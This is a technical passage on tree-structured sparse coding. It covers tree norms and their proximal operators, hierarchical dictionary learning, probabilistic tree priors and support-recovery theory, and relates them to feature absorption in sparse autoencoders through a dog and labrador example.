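Comparing the two spike-and-slab AMP methods gives the clearest estimate of how much the tree helps. Adding the tree lowered the error by 2.65 dB, or about 46%. Part of this gain may come from the variances, because the version with the tree also learned a separate variance for each level, while the other used one variance for all coefficients.

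Probabilistic methods can be faster than convex ones. AMP with the tree took a tenth as long as the L1 method. It was also faster than AMP without the tree, because it needed fewer iterations. The tree passes took about 0.02 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for the AMP part. Accuracy also depends on how the algorithm uses the prior. The reweighted L1 method also used a hidden Markov tree but had the highest error, which Som and Schniter attribute to the ad hoc way it used the tree.

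The advantage also depends on how much the data leave undetermined. With 12,500 measurements, the L1 method beat the spike-and-slab version of AMP with the tree on one type of image, but it did not beat the two-Gaussian version.

These results may not hold for learned dictionaries, because the theory behind AMP assumes a measurement matrix with independent Gaussian entries. Atoms for related features can be strongly correlated, as in the absorbed dictionary.

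### Strict and soft implication

The strict greedy method in the table comes from *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (2008), which proves that the method can recover K nonzero coefficients from a number of measurements proportional to K. The method improved on ordinary greedy search by only 0.55 dB. Since it differs from AMP in more than its tree, the table does not show whether soft implication is better than strict implication.

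An example in Baraniuk's *Optimal Tree Approximation with Wavelets* shows how a strict tree constraint can increase approximation error. The nonzero coefficients have squares of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 3, and the approximation may use four atoms. Without the constraint, the best approximation drops the smallest coefficient, for a squared error of 3. In the tree, two zero coefficients separate the coefficient whose square is 8 from the root, so the best rooted subtree leaves it out and the error rises to 8. A soft prior can keep that coefficient without activating its ancestors if the evidence is strong enough.

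For a learned dictionary, the same freedom can be harmful, because a soft prior only discourages "labrador" without "dog", the pattern that absorption produces.

### When the transition probabilities are learned

A probabilistic prior can learn that "labrador" is rarer than "poodle", whereas the user of a convex penalty has to set such differences through weights. But if the dictionary is learned too, the transition probabilities can adapt to absorption. With the earlier proportions of 80% non-dogs, 10% other dogs, 5% labradors and 5% poodles, the best-fitting probabilities are:

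| Dictionary | Probability of "dog" atom | "Labrador" atom if "dog" is active | "Labrador" atom if "dog" is inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Absorbed | 0.10 | 0 | 0.056 |

The "poodle" atom has the same conditional probabilities as "labrador". The average log probability of the supports is −0.725 for the intended dictionary and −0.711 for the absorbed one, so the fitted prior slightly favors absorption, because its probabilities make "dog" exclude its children. Fixing the probability of a child without its parent at 0.01 reverses the ranking, to −0.74 for the intended dictionary and −0.80 for the absorbed one. Keeping this probability low and learning only the others therefore helps protect the parent. This comparison ignores the sizes of the coefficients, which can also help distinguish dictionaries.

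Giving a probability its own prior is one way to keep it low. A Beta prior works like a set of imaginary earlier observations. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0.5 and the weight of 100 observations, and the child is active in 2 of the 20 cases where the parent is active. The estimate is then (50 + 2)/(100 + 20) = 0.43, far from the observed rate of 0.1. With 2,000 out of 20,000 cases, the estimate is 0.102, so the prior matters most for rare features.

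In their experiments, Som and Schniter set this prior's weight at each level to the number of coefficients at that level. The prior therefore accounted for at least half of every estimate of the probability that a child of an active parent is active.

Settings for the coefficients' variances can matter just as much. When Som and Schniter swapped these settings between MCMC and variational inference, the error rose by 1.55 dB for MCMC and 1.69 dB for variational inference. The 1.69 dB increase is enough to make variational inference with the tree worse than AMP without it.

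### Use in sparse autoencoders

Few SAEs use these priors, and perhaps none yet uses a full tree-structured spike-and-slab prior. The closest recent work uses only part of the idea. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* builds parents and children into the network's architecture. *Priors in Time* (2025) interprets SAE training objectives as priors, but it studies dependence between tokens instead of between parents and children. It shows that the usual sparsity penalties assume that the codes of successive tokens are independent and that the number of active features stays about the same throughout a text.

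Computation on the tree is likely to be less of an obstacle than getting reliable evidence for each latent in a single pass when the atoms overlap. With two states and 16,384 latents, the passes of Durand and colleagues take roughly 400,000 operations per token if each parent has only a few children, while an encoder for activation vectors with 2,000 entries needs about 33 million multiplications. Gradient descent can also train through the passes, because they consist of sums, products and divisions.

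## Computing tree-sparse codes and learning the dictionary

For a fixed dictionary, finding the best code under the tree norm is a convex problem, but the norm has a kink wherever a group becomes zero, and ordinary gradient methods rarely land exactly on these zeros. Kim and Xing smoothed the norm because overlapping groups rule out simple closed-form updates and general-purpose interior-point solvers do not scale to large problems. *Convex and Network Flow Optimization for Structured Sparsity* (Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) points out that codes computed with this kind of smoothing can violate the intended structure. Jenatton and colleagues found an exact method that is nearly as simple as the one for the L1 penalty.

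### One shrinkage step per node

The method relies on a proximal step, like the one for the exclusive lasso. The proximal operator of a penalty takes an input vector u and returns the vector v that minimizes

½‖u − v‖² + λΩ(v).

When the atoms are orthogonal and have length 1, applying the proximal operator once to the best unpenalized code gives the penalized code. For the L1 penalty, the operator moves every coefficient toward zero by λ, stopping at zero. For a single group with an L2 norm penalty, it is the group lasso's shrinkage.

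Jenatton and colleagues prove that the tree norm's operator is a sequence of these single-group steps, one for each node, as long as every node comes after all its descendants. Take a root with two children, the input (3, 2, 0.5) with the root first, and a threshold λω_g of 1 for every group:

1. Each child is a group of its own and moves toward zero by 1. This gives (3, 1, 0).
2. The root's group contains all three coefficients and now has length √10 ≈ 3.16. Multiplying it by 1 − 1/√10 ≈ 0.68 gives (2.05, 0.68, 0).

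Starting with the root instead gives (2.18, 0.45, 0). The objective is then 4.34, compared with 4.29 for the correct order.

The order matters because every group must meet a condition at the solution. The solution equals the input minus one correction per group, and if a group stays active, its correction must have length λω_g and point in the same direction as the group's final coefficients. The root step multiplies all the coefficients by the same factor, so the directions within the smaller groups don't change and their conditions still hold. In the reverse order, the root's correction points along (3, 2, 0.5), but the later steps leave coefficients that point along (2.18, 0.45, 0), so the root's condition fails.

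With L∞ norms, the step for a group lowers its largest coefficients to a common level, removing a total of λω_g. In the example, the root step turns (3, 1, 0) into (2, 1, 0). The same order of steps works because the largest coefficients in a smaller group remain its largest, though others may tie with them. Jenatton and colleagues also show that a single pass can fail for every other Lq norm except L1.

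With L∞ norms, the number of operations is proportional to the number of atoms times the depth of the tree, since each coefficient is processed once for itself and once for each ancestor. With L2 norms, it is proportional to the number of atoms alone, since an upward pass computes the shrinkage factors and a downward pass multiplies them. In the example, the children's factors are 0.5 and 0, so the root's squared length is 3² + (0.5 × 2)² = 10. The root's factor is therefore 0.68, and the first child's final value is 2 × 0.5 × 0.68. For 262,144 coefficients, the operator took 0.013 seconds with L2 norms and 0.02 seconds with L∞ norms on one processor core. Methods without a tree were about seven or eight times faster.

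### Nonnegative codes can break the tree

SAE codes and topic proportions cannot be negative. Setting negative inputs to zero before applying the operator enforces this constraint, but Jenatton and colleagues warn that the resulting supports may no longer obey the parent–child rule.

Suppose the inputs are −1 for "dog" and 3 for "labrador", with thresholds of 1. Without the nonnegativity constraint, the L2 operator returns (−0.55, 1.11), so both atoms are active. With the constraint, the input becomes (0, 3) and the result is (0, 1), which activates the child without its parent. This can happen because the tree norm adds little penalty for activating the parent of an active child but doesn't force the parent to be active. If the parent's coefficient would otherwise be negative, the constraint keeps it at zero. Users of nonnegative codes should therefore check how often children are active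 without their parents, or add an explicit limit, such as requiring each child's coefficient to be no larger than its parent's.

### From the operator to a full code

Most learned dictionaries do not have orthogonal atoms, so one application of the operator is not enough. Proximal gradient descent alternates between a step that reduces the reconstruction error and a step that applies the operator:

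α ← Prox(α − (1/L) Dᵀ(Dα − x)),

where Prox uses λ/L in place of λ, and L is at least the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. Strongly correlated atoms make L larger and the steps shorter.

Jenatton and colleagues use FISTA, an accelerated version that applies the same update to a combination of the previous estimates. After k steps, its objective is guaranteed to be within a constant times 1/k² of the minimum, compared with a constant times 1/k for the plain version.

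Among six optimization methods tested on noisy image patches with a dictionary of 151 atoms, at three levels of sparsity, FISTA was the fastest in most cases. A method that repeatedly solves reweighted least-squares problems was comparably fast only at the lowest sparsity, and it produced small values instead of exact zeros. FISTA also did best overall in a much larger test, a cancer classification problem with about 780,000 variables and a tree built by clustering genes.

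The tree adds little computation to each step, but the number of steps matters. With 16,384 atoms and activation vectors of 2,000 entries, the two products with D in each step take about 65 million multiplications, twice as many as one pass of an SAE encoder. A hundred steps would therefore take as much computation as 200 encoder passes.

### Denoising with a fixed tree

Wavelets allow the penalty to be tested without dictionary learning. Because they are orthogonal, applying the operator once gives the code. Jenatton and colleagues added noise to 12 standard images, with five noise samples per setting, and chose the λ that gave the best reconstruction of each image. The table shows the results for one type of wavelet as peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels. Higher is better, and a gain of 1 dB means about 20% less squared error. The noise level is the standard deviation on a brightness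 scale from 0 to 255.

| Penalty | Noise 5 | Noise 25 | Noise 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 34.64 | 25.04 | 19.56 |
| Number of active tree groups | 34.95 | 25.84 | 20.45 |
| L1 | 35.74 | 25.76 | 19.67 |
| L∞ tree norm | 36.00 | 26.54 | 20.87 |
| L2 tree norm | 36.14 | 26.90 | 21.40 |

The L2 tree norm gave a squared error about 9% lower than the L1 penalty at the lowest noise level and 33% lower at the highest. It may help that the tree norm shrinks deep atoms more, since fine-scale wavelet coefficients tend to be small in photographs.

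The second row uses the count that the tree norm approximates. For orthogonal atoms, a pass from the leaves to the root also minimizes this objective exactly, keeping a subtree only if it reduces the error by more than its penalty. For the input (3, 2, 0.5) and λ = 1, it returns (3, 2, 0), without shrinking the values it keeps. The convex norms still denoised better, although Jenatton and colleagues caution that this ranking might not hold in other settings.

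### Learning the atoms

To learn the dictionary as well, Jenatton and colleagues minimize the average of ½‖x − Dα‖² + λΩ(α) over the data, with each atom's length limited to 1. Their procedure alternates between codes and atoms:

1. Choose a tree, a value of λ and a starting dictionary.
2. With the dictionary fixed, compute the code of every data point by FISTA, starting from its code in the previous round.
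3. With the codes fixed, update the atoms one at a time. Let rᵢ be the part of data point i that the other atoms leave unexplained, and αᵢⱼ the coefficient of atom j. The best atom without a length limit is Σᵢ αᵢⱼrᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢⱼ². If it is longer than 1, shorten it to length 1. Go through all the atoms about five times.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective hardly decreases.

The tree affects the dictionary update only through the codes. A parent atom is usually active on every data point that uses one of its descendants, so its update averages over all those points. Each child is fitted to the residual on fewer data points. An atom that is inactive on every data point has no update, because both sums are zero.

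Computing every code before changing the dictionary is slow for large datasets. Mairal and colleagues describe an online alternative that draws a small batch of data points, computes their codes and updates the dictionary with one gradient step before drawing the next batch.

### Starting points and local minima

The objective is convex in either the codes or the dictionary when the other is fixed, but not in both together, so different starting dictionaries can lead to different local minima. The starting atoms should at least differ from one another. In the online version, two sibling leaves with identical atoms receive identical gradient steps and cannot separate as long as their codes match.

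Jenatton and colleagues ran their image-patch experiments four times, with a new starting dictionary and new corruption of the test patches each time. The standard deviation of the error was at most 0.5% of its mean, and they concluded that the method does not seem to get trapped in bad local minima. The similar errors are good evidence that one run is enough for reconstruction, but they don't show that the runs found the same atoms, which matters more for interpreting the atoms.

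### Flat and tree-shaped dictionaries of image patches

The patch experiments used 100,000 patches of 8 × 8 pixels from photographs, half for training and a quarter each for validation and testing. The team trained the dictionaries on complete patches. For each test patch, they deleted some pixels, computed a code from the rest and used the full atoms to fill in the missing ones. They compared dictionaries learned with the L∞ tree norm, with all weights equal to 1, to ordinary sparse dictionaries of the same size.

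| Missing pixels | Error, flat dictionary | Error, tree dictionary | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.3 | 18.6 | 4% |
| 60% | 26.8 | 25.7 | 4% |
| 70% | 36.7 | 35.0 | 5% |
| 80% | 50.6 | 48.0 | 5% |
| 90% | 72.1 | 65.9 | 9% |

Because the patches have length 1, the errors are percentages of a patch's squared length. The tree helped most when about six of the 64 pixels were known, and even then about two thirds of the squared length remained unexplained. Many codes fit so few known pixels, so the penalty has more influence on the choice. A language model's activation vectors have no missing entries, so a tree may improve their reconstruction much less.

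The method cannot choose the tree's shape, so Jenatton and colleagues tried 21 balanced trees with three or four levels and selected the best on the validation patches. The smallest had a root, five children and two grandchildren under each child, for 16 atoms in total. The largest had 401 atoms. With 90% of the pixels missing, every three-level tree had a lower error than the flat dictionary of the same size. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding one particular shape, and a low error is weak evidence that any given shape is correct.

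The learned atoms usually showed coarse patterns near the root and fine ones near the leaves. Mairal and colleagues observed that children often looked like sharper versions of their parents, and *Proximal Methods for Sparse Hierarchical Dictionary Learning* (Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues, 2010) also reported high correlations between parents and children. Partial absorption would produce such correlations, but the true image features may also be correlated, and the patches have no known true features to compare with the learned atoms.

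### Topic hierarchies from text

For text, each data point is a document's word frequencies, and each atom is a topic, a set of nonnegative word weights that add up to 1. Jenatton and colleagues learned a tree of 13 topics from 1,714 papers from the NIPS machine learning conference between 1988 and 1999, using a vocabulary of 8,274 words. The root contained common function words, and the topics below it covered areas such as neuroscience, optimization and learning theory.

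This arrangement is easy to read, but the penalty encourages it. The root is active in nearly every document, so it is the best place for words that nearly all of them contain. The team chose λ by hand for this example and did not measure the quality of the hierarchy.

A second experiment tested whether the topics were useful for classifying 1,425 postings from two online discussion groups, one about atheism and one about religion. For each of ten random splits, a linear classifier learned from the topic coefficients of 1,000 postings and predicted the group of the other 425. The trees were binary, with 3 to 63 topics.

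Tree-shaped and flat dictionaries performed about equally well, though the tree made the topics easier to interpret. Both did better than three other ways of compressing the text, including latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard probabilistic topic model. A classifier that used all 13,312 words directly was more accurate than all of these methods, at 90.9%.

### Pruning a larger tree

Mairal and colleagues start with a large tree and remove branches during learning, instead of comparing fixed shapes. To do this, they add a second penalty, equal to λ₂ times the sum, over all subtrees, of the largest absolute coefficient that any atom in the subtree has on any data point. This penalty can switch off a subtree for the whole dataset, rather than for one data point at a time as the tree norm does.

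Solving the combined problem exactly for 50,000 patches and up to 400 atoms involves a graph with about 40 million nodes. The team therefore kept the tree fixed most of the time and pruned it every few steps, using a random subset of 10,000 patches. On very noisy patches, the pruned trees gave significantly lower errors than both flat dictionaries and fixed trees for some dictionary sizes. At lower noise levels, they found no significant improvement.

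Pruning can only remove branches, so it cannot move a misplaced feature to another parent. It also tends to remove rare features first. Suppose a leaf's atom is orthogonal to the others and has a coefficient of 1 on a fraction f of the data points. If its parent's coefficients are larger and the shrinkage from the tree norm is negligible, the second penalty removes the leaf once λ₂ reaches f. It would remove a breed feature that appears on 0.1% of tokens at λ₂ = 0.001, but keep one that appears on 10% until λ₂ = 0.1. Many language-model features are rare, so λ₂ would have to be very small to keep them.

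### Groups that overlap without forming a tree

When a feature has two parents, their groups overlap but neither contains the other, and a single pass no longer gives the exact solution. For example, suppose the groups are {dog, guide dog}, {working animal, guide dog} and {guide dog}, with L∞ norms and thresholds of 1. For the input (2, 2, 4), ordered as dog, working animal, guide dog, the solution is (1.67, 1.67, 1.67). A single pass that shrinks "guide dog", then the "dog" group, then the "working animal" group returns (2, 1.5, 1.5). Swapping the last two steps returns (1.5, 2, 1.5), so the result also depends on the arbitrary order of the two parent groups.

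*Network Flow Algorithms for Structured Sparsity* (Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues, 2010) showed how to solve the L∞ case exactly by treating shrinkage as a flow through a network. Each group can send up to λω_g units of flow to its members, and the flow that reaches an atom is the amount subtracted from its coefficient. The best flow minimizes the sum of the squared remaining coefficients. In the example, the "dog" group sends a third of a unit to "dog" and two thirds to "guide dog". The "working animal" group divides its unit in the same way, and the third group sends its whole unit to "guide dog".

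To find the best flow, the algorithm first ignores the individual groups and divides the total capacity optimally among the atoms. It then checks whether the network can deliver those amounts. If it cannot, the algorithm cuts the network at the bottleneck and solves the two parts separately. This method scales to millions of variables, but for an image with 262,144 coefficients and about as many overlapping groups, it took four to six seconds, roughly 200 to 300 times as long as the L∞ tree operator.

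Mairal and colleagues knew of no efficient exact algorithm for L2 norms, so they gave each group its own copy of its coefficients and repeatedly adjusted the copies until they matched. The results often contain small values instead of exact zeros, so the user has to choose a cutoff to determine the support.

Overlapping groups can be worth the extra computing time even when a natural tree exists. In a second denoising test on the same 12 images, Mairal and colleagues compared the L∞ tree norm with a penalty on overlapping 2 × 2 blocks of neighboring wavelet coefficients. The blocks did better at every noise level, by 0.30 dB at noise level 25 and 0.07 dB at 100. Part of the tree norm's advantage over L1 may therefore come from grouping related coefficients rather than from the hierarchy. The weights also mattered. With weights tuned by depth, the L∞ tree norm reached 21.49 dB at noise level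 100, compared with 20.87 dB in the earlier test with equal weights, even though all the images now shared one value of λ.

They also learned 400 atoms from image patches, using overlapping groups on a 20 × 20 grid instead of a tree. The patches again came from photographs but were preprocessed differently, and similar atoms ended up next to each other on the grid. The same kind of data can thus produce an orderly tree or map, depending on the chosen groups.

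## Recovering the active features when the dictionary is known

A code can reconstruct a data point well and still use the wrong atoms. To study when a structured prior finds the right ones, suppose each data point is x = Dα plus noise and the user knows D exactly. The spark of D determines whether another sparse code could fit a noiseless x equally well. Even when none could, a penalized method can miss the true code, because the penalty shrinks the coefficients and the method may activate wrong atoms to compensate.

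Most of the theory comes from regression, where the atoms are the predictors, the coefficients are the unknowns and each entry of x is one observation.

### The condition for the L1 penalty

Statisticians call regression with an L1 penalty the lasso. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, give an almost exact condition for it to find the right support. Let D_A contain the truly active atoms, and let s list the signs of their coefficients. The irrepresentable condition requires every inactive atom d to satisfy

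|dᵀD_A(D_AᵀD_A)⁻¹s| ≤ 1 − η

for some fixed margin η > 0. To compute the left side, approximate d as closely as possible by a weighted sum of the active atoms, then add up the weights, reversing those whose atoms have negative coefficients. The condition fails if the active atoms represent too much of an inactive one.

This quantity matters because the ℓ₁ penalty shrinks coefficients. Even without noise, minimizing ½‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁ using only the right atoms leaves a residual. The residual's inner product with each active atom is λ times the sign of that atom's coefficient, so its inner product with d is λ times the quantity between the bars. If the inner product with d exceeds λ in absolute value, activating d lowers the objective.

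Zhao and Yu's main theorem uses the objective ‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁ for a data point with n entries. It assumes the following:

- The number of atoms and the true code stay the same as n grows.
- The matrix DᵀD/n approaches a positive definite limit, so the atoms remain linearly independent.
- No single entry dominates, meaning that the largest squared length of a row of D, divided by n, goes to zero.
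- The noise is independent across entries, with mean zero and the same finite variance.
- The irrepresentable condition holds.
- λ grows faster than √n but more slowly than n.

Then the probability that every coefficient has the right sign, counting zero as a sign, approaches 1. The condition is also nearly necessary. If the quantity stays at 1 or above for some inactive atom, this probability does not approach 1, even with the best λ for each data point.

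An activation vector has a fixed number of entries, so n cannot grow. More entries would average out the noise, so the practical equivalent is noise that is small compared with the coefficients. The theorem also excludes dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. Zhao and Yu cover such dictionaries in another theorem, for Gaussian noise, which requires clear independence only among the active atoms. It also limits how many atoms can be active and how small their coefficients can be.

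The condition is hard to meet when many atoms are active. Zhao and Yu drew 1,000 random matrices of inner products for each of several sizes. With 32 of 256 atoms active, 19.5% of the matrices met the condition, and with 64 active, none did. In another simulation, with 5 of 32 predictors active, the lasso almost always found the right signs when the largest value in the condition was well below 1, and almost never when it was above 1.3.

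If q atoms are active, the condition holds whenever all cosines between different atoms are below 1/(2q − 1) in absolute value. This test is simpler than the condition itself but stricter. For ten active atoms, the limit is about 0.053, and cosines between related features can easily exceed it.

### A child atom close to its ancestors

If only one atom is active, the L1 penalty passes the test unless another atom points along the same line. A failure therefore needs at least two active atoms. Let "animal" and "dog" be orthogonal atoms of length 1, and suppose that the "labrador" atom contains part of both:

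labrador = ⅔ animal + ⅔ dog + ⅓ e,

where e is a direction of its own, orthogonal to the other two. This atom also has length 1, and its cosine with the sum of its ancestors is 0.94.

A dog of another breed has the vector animal + dog. The weights for the inactive "labrador" atom add up to 4/3, so the condition fails. For λ below 1/3, the L1 code is (1 − 3λ, 1 − 3λ, 3λ), in the order animal, dog, labrador. For λ from 1/3 up to 4/3, only "labrador" is active. No positive λ gives the right support, even without noise.

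Zhao and Yu used the same weights in a simulated regression with 1,000 observations. When the two true coefficients were 2 and 3, the lasso selected the irrelevant predictor first and never dropped it. When they were −2 and 3, the weights canceled and the lasso found the right support. SAE coefficients are never negative, so this cancellation cannot occur.

One remedy that worked in Zhao and Yu's simulations is to use the L1 penalty only to shortlist features, then search over subsets of that shortlist. In the example, "animal" and "dog" already fit the data point exactly, so the search would drop "labrador".

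### Recovering whole groups

Bach (2007), in *Consistency of the Group Lasso and Multiple Kernel Learning*, extends the condition to groups that do not overlap. A group has a direction instead of a sign, so u replaces s. For each active group, u contains the group's coefficients, scaled to have length ω_g. Every inactive group h must then satisfy

‖D_hᵀD_A(D_AᵀD_A)⁻¹u‖ < ω_h,

where D_A now contains all atoms of the active groups. Bach proves that this is sufficient for finding the right groups as n grows, for a fixed number of groups and linearly independent atoms. The version with ≤ is necessary for getting both the groups and the coefficients right. The gap between the two versions is real. A sign has only two possible values, so its estimate eventually stops changing, but the estimated direction of a larger group keeps varying slightly with the noise.

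Whether the condition holds can depend on the weights. If "animal" and "dog" form one group and "labrador" another, both with weight 1, the value for "labrador" is 0.94 when the active coefficients are equal, and the method succeeds. If the group of two has its usual weight of √2 instead, the value is again 4/3 and the condition fails. Bach notes that lowering the weights of active groups and raising those of inactive ones can always satisfy the condition. Since this requires knowing which groups are active, he proposes an adaptive method that sets the weights from the data.

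Grouping "animal" with "dog" has an obvious drawback, because a cat would then activate "dog" as well. Huang and Zhang (2009), in *The Benefit of Group Sparsity*, measure the effect of such mismatches. They call a code (g, k) strongly group-sparse if g groups, with at most k atoms in total, cover its support. With high probability, and ignoring constants, the squared errors of the estimated codes are at most about

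(k + g ln m)/n for the group lasso and (s ln p)/n for the L1 penalty,

where m is the number of groups, p the number of atoms and s the number of active atoms. The group lasso has fewer choices to make, since it selects among m groups instead of p atoms. In exchange, its error depends on all k atoms in the selected groups, including the inactive ones.

Suppose 20 of 16,384 atoms are active. If they fill five groups of four, the numerator is about 62 for the group lasso and 194 for the L1 penalty. If they consist of a parent and one child in each of ten families of 128 atoms, the group lasso's numerator rises to about 1,330. These are upper bounds, so the actual errors may differ less, but the direction of the difference agrees with Huang and Zhang's simulations.

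In those simulations, 64 of 512 coefficients were active, and each method had 192 observations. In an example where the active coefficients exactly filled 16 groups of four, the relative error was 0.04 with the group lasso and 0.34 with the L1 penalty. In another, the groups were too large, containing four times as many atoms as were active, and the error was 0.67 with the group lasso and 0.36 with L1. The group lasso also did worse than L1 when the active groups had one member each and many other groups were large.

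A group works well when its atoms nearly always occur together, so a whole family of breeds is a poor group for ordinary text.

### What a tree norm recovers

In *Structured Variable Selection with Sparsity-Inducing Norms*, Jenatton and colleagues prove a similar theorem for sums of L2 norms over overlapping groups, which include the tree norm. Under its conditions, the theorem guarantees that the method recovers the hull of the true support, the smallest allowed support that contains it. In a tree, the hull adds every missing ancestor, so if a data point contains "labrador" without "dog", the method activates "dog" too. The method therefore finds the true support only if that support already includes every ancestor of its features.

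The condition again compares the residual with the amount the penalty can offset. For each active atom, the sum of ω_gα_j/‖α_g‖ over all its groups replaces the sign. The penalty terms for entirely inactive groups must be able to offset the resulting effect on the inactive atoms.

In the labrador example, "animal" belongs to one active group and "dog" to two, so with weights of 1 their terms are 0.71 and 1.71. The value for "labrador" is ⅔ × (0.71 + 1.71) = 1.61, of which its own group can offset only 1. The table shows the codes for a dog of another breed.

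| Penalty | Value for "labrador", relative to its weight | Code at λ = 0.1 (animal, dog, labrador) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.33 | (0.70, 0.70, 0.30) |
| L2 tree norm, all weights 1 | 1.61 | (0.81, 0.72, 0.17) |
| L2 tree norm, weight 2 on the "labrador" group | 0.80 | (0.93, 0.83, 0) |
| Group lasso, {animal, dog} and {labrador}, weights 1 | 0.94 | (0.93, 0.93, 0) |

The tree norm reduces the false coefficient on "labrador" but does not remove it. The wrong support {animal, dog, labrador} is a rooted subtree, so the parent–child rule allows it. Doubling the weight on "labrador" removes the false coefficient for other breeds, but at λ = 0.1 the method then misses real labradors whose coefficient on that atom is below about 0.35.

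The tree norm still keeps ancestors that the L1 penalty drops. For a labrador whose vector is animal + dog + labrador, the L1 penalty at λ = 0.5 activates only the "labrador" atom, with a coefficient of 1.83.

Jenatton and colleagues also bound the probability of selecting the wrong hull when there are more atoms than observations. Their bound depends on the groups, on the smallest active coefficient and on how close the true support is to its hull. In one case they work out, where the atoms form a sequence and the weights compensate for the overlaps between groups, the number of observations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of atoms, as it does for L1. These results show that the method can recover a structured support, but they don't show that it needs fewer observations than L1.

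### Recovery with latent groups

The latent group lasso builds the support from whole groups, so Obozinski and colleagues ask whether it selects the right groups. Their theorem assumes a fixed number of linearly independent atoms, which excludes most SAE dictionaries. It also requires a certain quantity to stay below a limit, which can be hard to achieve even when all the atoms are orthogonal. For the L1 penalty, the corresponding quantity is zero when the atoms are orthogonal, which is the best possible case. With latent groups, an inactive group may share atoms with an active one, and the shared atoms alone can bring the quantity close to the limit.

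Ancestor groups always overlap in this way. The group for "labrador" is {animal, dog, labrador} and that for "poodle" is {animal, dog, poodle}. Suppose a group with k atoms has weight √k and a labrador has three equal coefficients. The "poodle" group then reaches √2 against a limit of √3, or 82% of the limit. For siblings at level k of a tree, the share is √((k − 1)/k), which is 95% at level ten. The condition still holds, but the margin is so small that slight noise can activate the wrong sibling. Obozinski and colleagues warn that ruling out a heavily overlapping group may take a lot of data.

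This penalty also fails with the correlated "labrador" atom from the earlier example. For a dog of another breed, the "labrador" group reaches 1.94, which exceeds its limit of 1.73.

For some collections of overlapping groups, no fixed weights make every union of groups recoverable. *Theoretical Properties of the Overlapping Groups Lasso* (2011) shows that performance also declines as the groups become more numerous and complex. Shallow trees are a relatively good case because each ancestor group has at most as many members as the tree has levels.

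### Counting the possible supports

A tree can reduce the data needed for recovery because it leaves fewer possible supports to tell apart. *Learning with Structured Sparsity* (2009) develops a general theory of this benefit that includes strong group sparsity as a special case. In *Model-Based Compressive Sensing*, Baraniuk, Cevher, Duarte and Hegde apply the idea to trees and give a recovery algorithm.

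Choosing 10 active atoms out of 1,000 allows about 2.6 × 10²³ supports. A binary tree with at least ten levels has only 16,796 rooted subtrees of 10 nodes. This is the tenth Catalan number, from the formula

(1/(K + 1)) × (2K choose K).

To connect this count to the data, the team uses the restricted isometry property. A dictionary D has the tree version of this property, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖α‖² ≤ ‖Dα‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖α‖²

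for every code α whose support is a rooted subtree of K nodes. The ordinary version makes the same demand for every support of size K. Both prevent very different codes from producing nearly the same data point, provided the property also covers the differences between codes.

Here D combines the wavelets with random measurements of the signal, and M is the number of measurements. For any single support, a random matrix is very likely to satisfy the inequality. Each additional support is another chance of failure, so the total risk is at most the number of supports times the risk for one. The risk for one falls exponentially with M, so M only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of supports, m_K. The sufficient number is

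M ≥ (2/(cδ²)) × (ln(2m_K) + K ln(12/δ) + t),

where c is a constant that depends on the type of random matrix, and the property fails with probability at most e⁻ᵗ.

Without a tree, ln m_K is about K ln(N/K) + K for N atoms, so the bound grows with K log(N/K). In a binary tree, m_K is at most (2e)ᴷ/(K + 1), so ln m_K is less than 1.7K for any N, and a number of measurements proportional to K is enough.

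The saving depends on the shape of the tree. The table gives the formula's values for 10 active atoms out of about 1,000, with δ = 0.1 and t left out.

| Allowed supports | Number | Sufficient measurements, relative to no structure |
|---|---|---|
| Any 10 atoms | 2.6 × 10²³ | 100% |
| Ten parents with 99 children each | 8.0 × 10¹⁵ | 83% |
| The same families, with at most one active child each | 2.7 × 10¹² | 75% |
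| Binary tree | 16,796 | 57% |

The parent–child rule helps much less in a wide hierarchy, like the one formed by words that start with the same letter, than in a binary tree. Making siblings mutually exclusive recovers part of the difference. The advantage of a binary tree also grows with dictionary size. With a million atoms, its bound is about a third of the unstructured bound.

### Recovery with a tree projection

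The algorithm modifies CoSaMP, a greedy method that alternates between guessing a support and fitting its coefficients. It starts with an empty code, so the residual is x itself, and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the inner product of every atom with the residual.
2. Find the rooted subtree of up to 2K nodes that captures the largest sum of squared inner products.
3. Combine it with the support from the previous round.
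4. Fit the coefficients on the combined support by least squares, without a penalty.
5. Keep the rooted subtree of K nodes with the largest sum of squared coefficients.
6. Subtract the new reconstruction from x to get the next residual.

Ordinary CoSaMP keeps the largest values in steps 2 and 5, wherever they are. Choosing the best rooted subtree instead is called a tree projection.

The guarantee assumes that the true support is a rooted subtree of K nodes and that D has the tree property with δ ≤ 0.1, for all sums of four such codes. If x = Dα + z, where z is the noise, then after i rounds the estimate differs from α by at most

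2⁻ⁱ‖α‖ + 15‖z‖.

After ten rounds, the first term is less than 0.1% of the length of α. The theorem bounds the error, which constrains the support indirectly. Leaving out an active atom causes an error at least as large as its coefficient, so the method must find every atom whose coefficient exceeds the bound. If it finds all K active atoms, it includes no false ones, because it can select only K atoms.

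The property is a strict requirement for a learned dictionary. In the labrador example, the codes (1, 1, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, 1) both satisfy the tree constraint and are 1.37 apart, but their data points are only 0.33 apart. The squared distance between the data points is therefore 0.06 times that between the codes, while the theorem requires a ratio of at least 0.9. The difference between the codes has support {animal, dog, labrador}, which the tree allows, so the tree version of the property is no easier to satisfy here than the ordinary one.

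### The measured savings

The team tested the algorithm on signals of 1,024 samples, each made of five cubic pieces. They replaced each signal with its best approximation on a rooted subtree of K wavelets, then took noiseless random measurements. On average over 500 trials per setting, the tree version recovered the signals almost perfectly from 3K measurements, while ordinary CoSaMP needed 5K.

In another test on the same kind of signal, ordinary CoSaMP needed about K more measurements when the signal length doubled. The number needed by the tree version stayed nearly constant, as the theory predicts.

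The advantage over the L1 penalty was smaller. Before testing with noise, the team looked for the fewest noiseless measurements that gave each method almost perfect recovery, and settled on 3.5K for the tree version, 4.5K for L1 and 5K for ordinary CoSaMP. The three methods were then similarly robust to noise.

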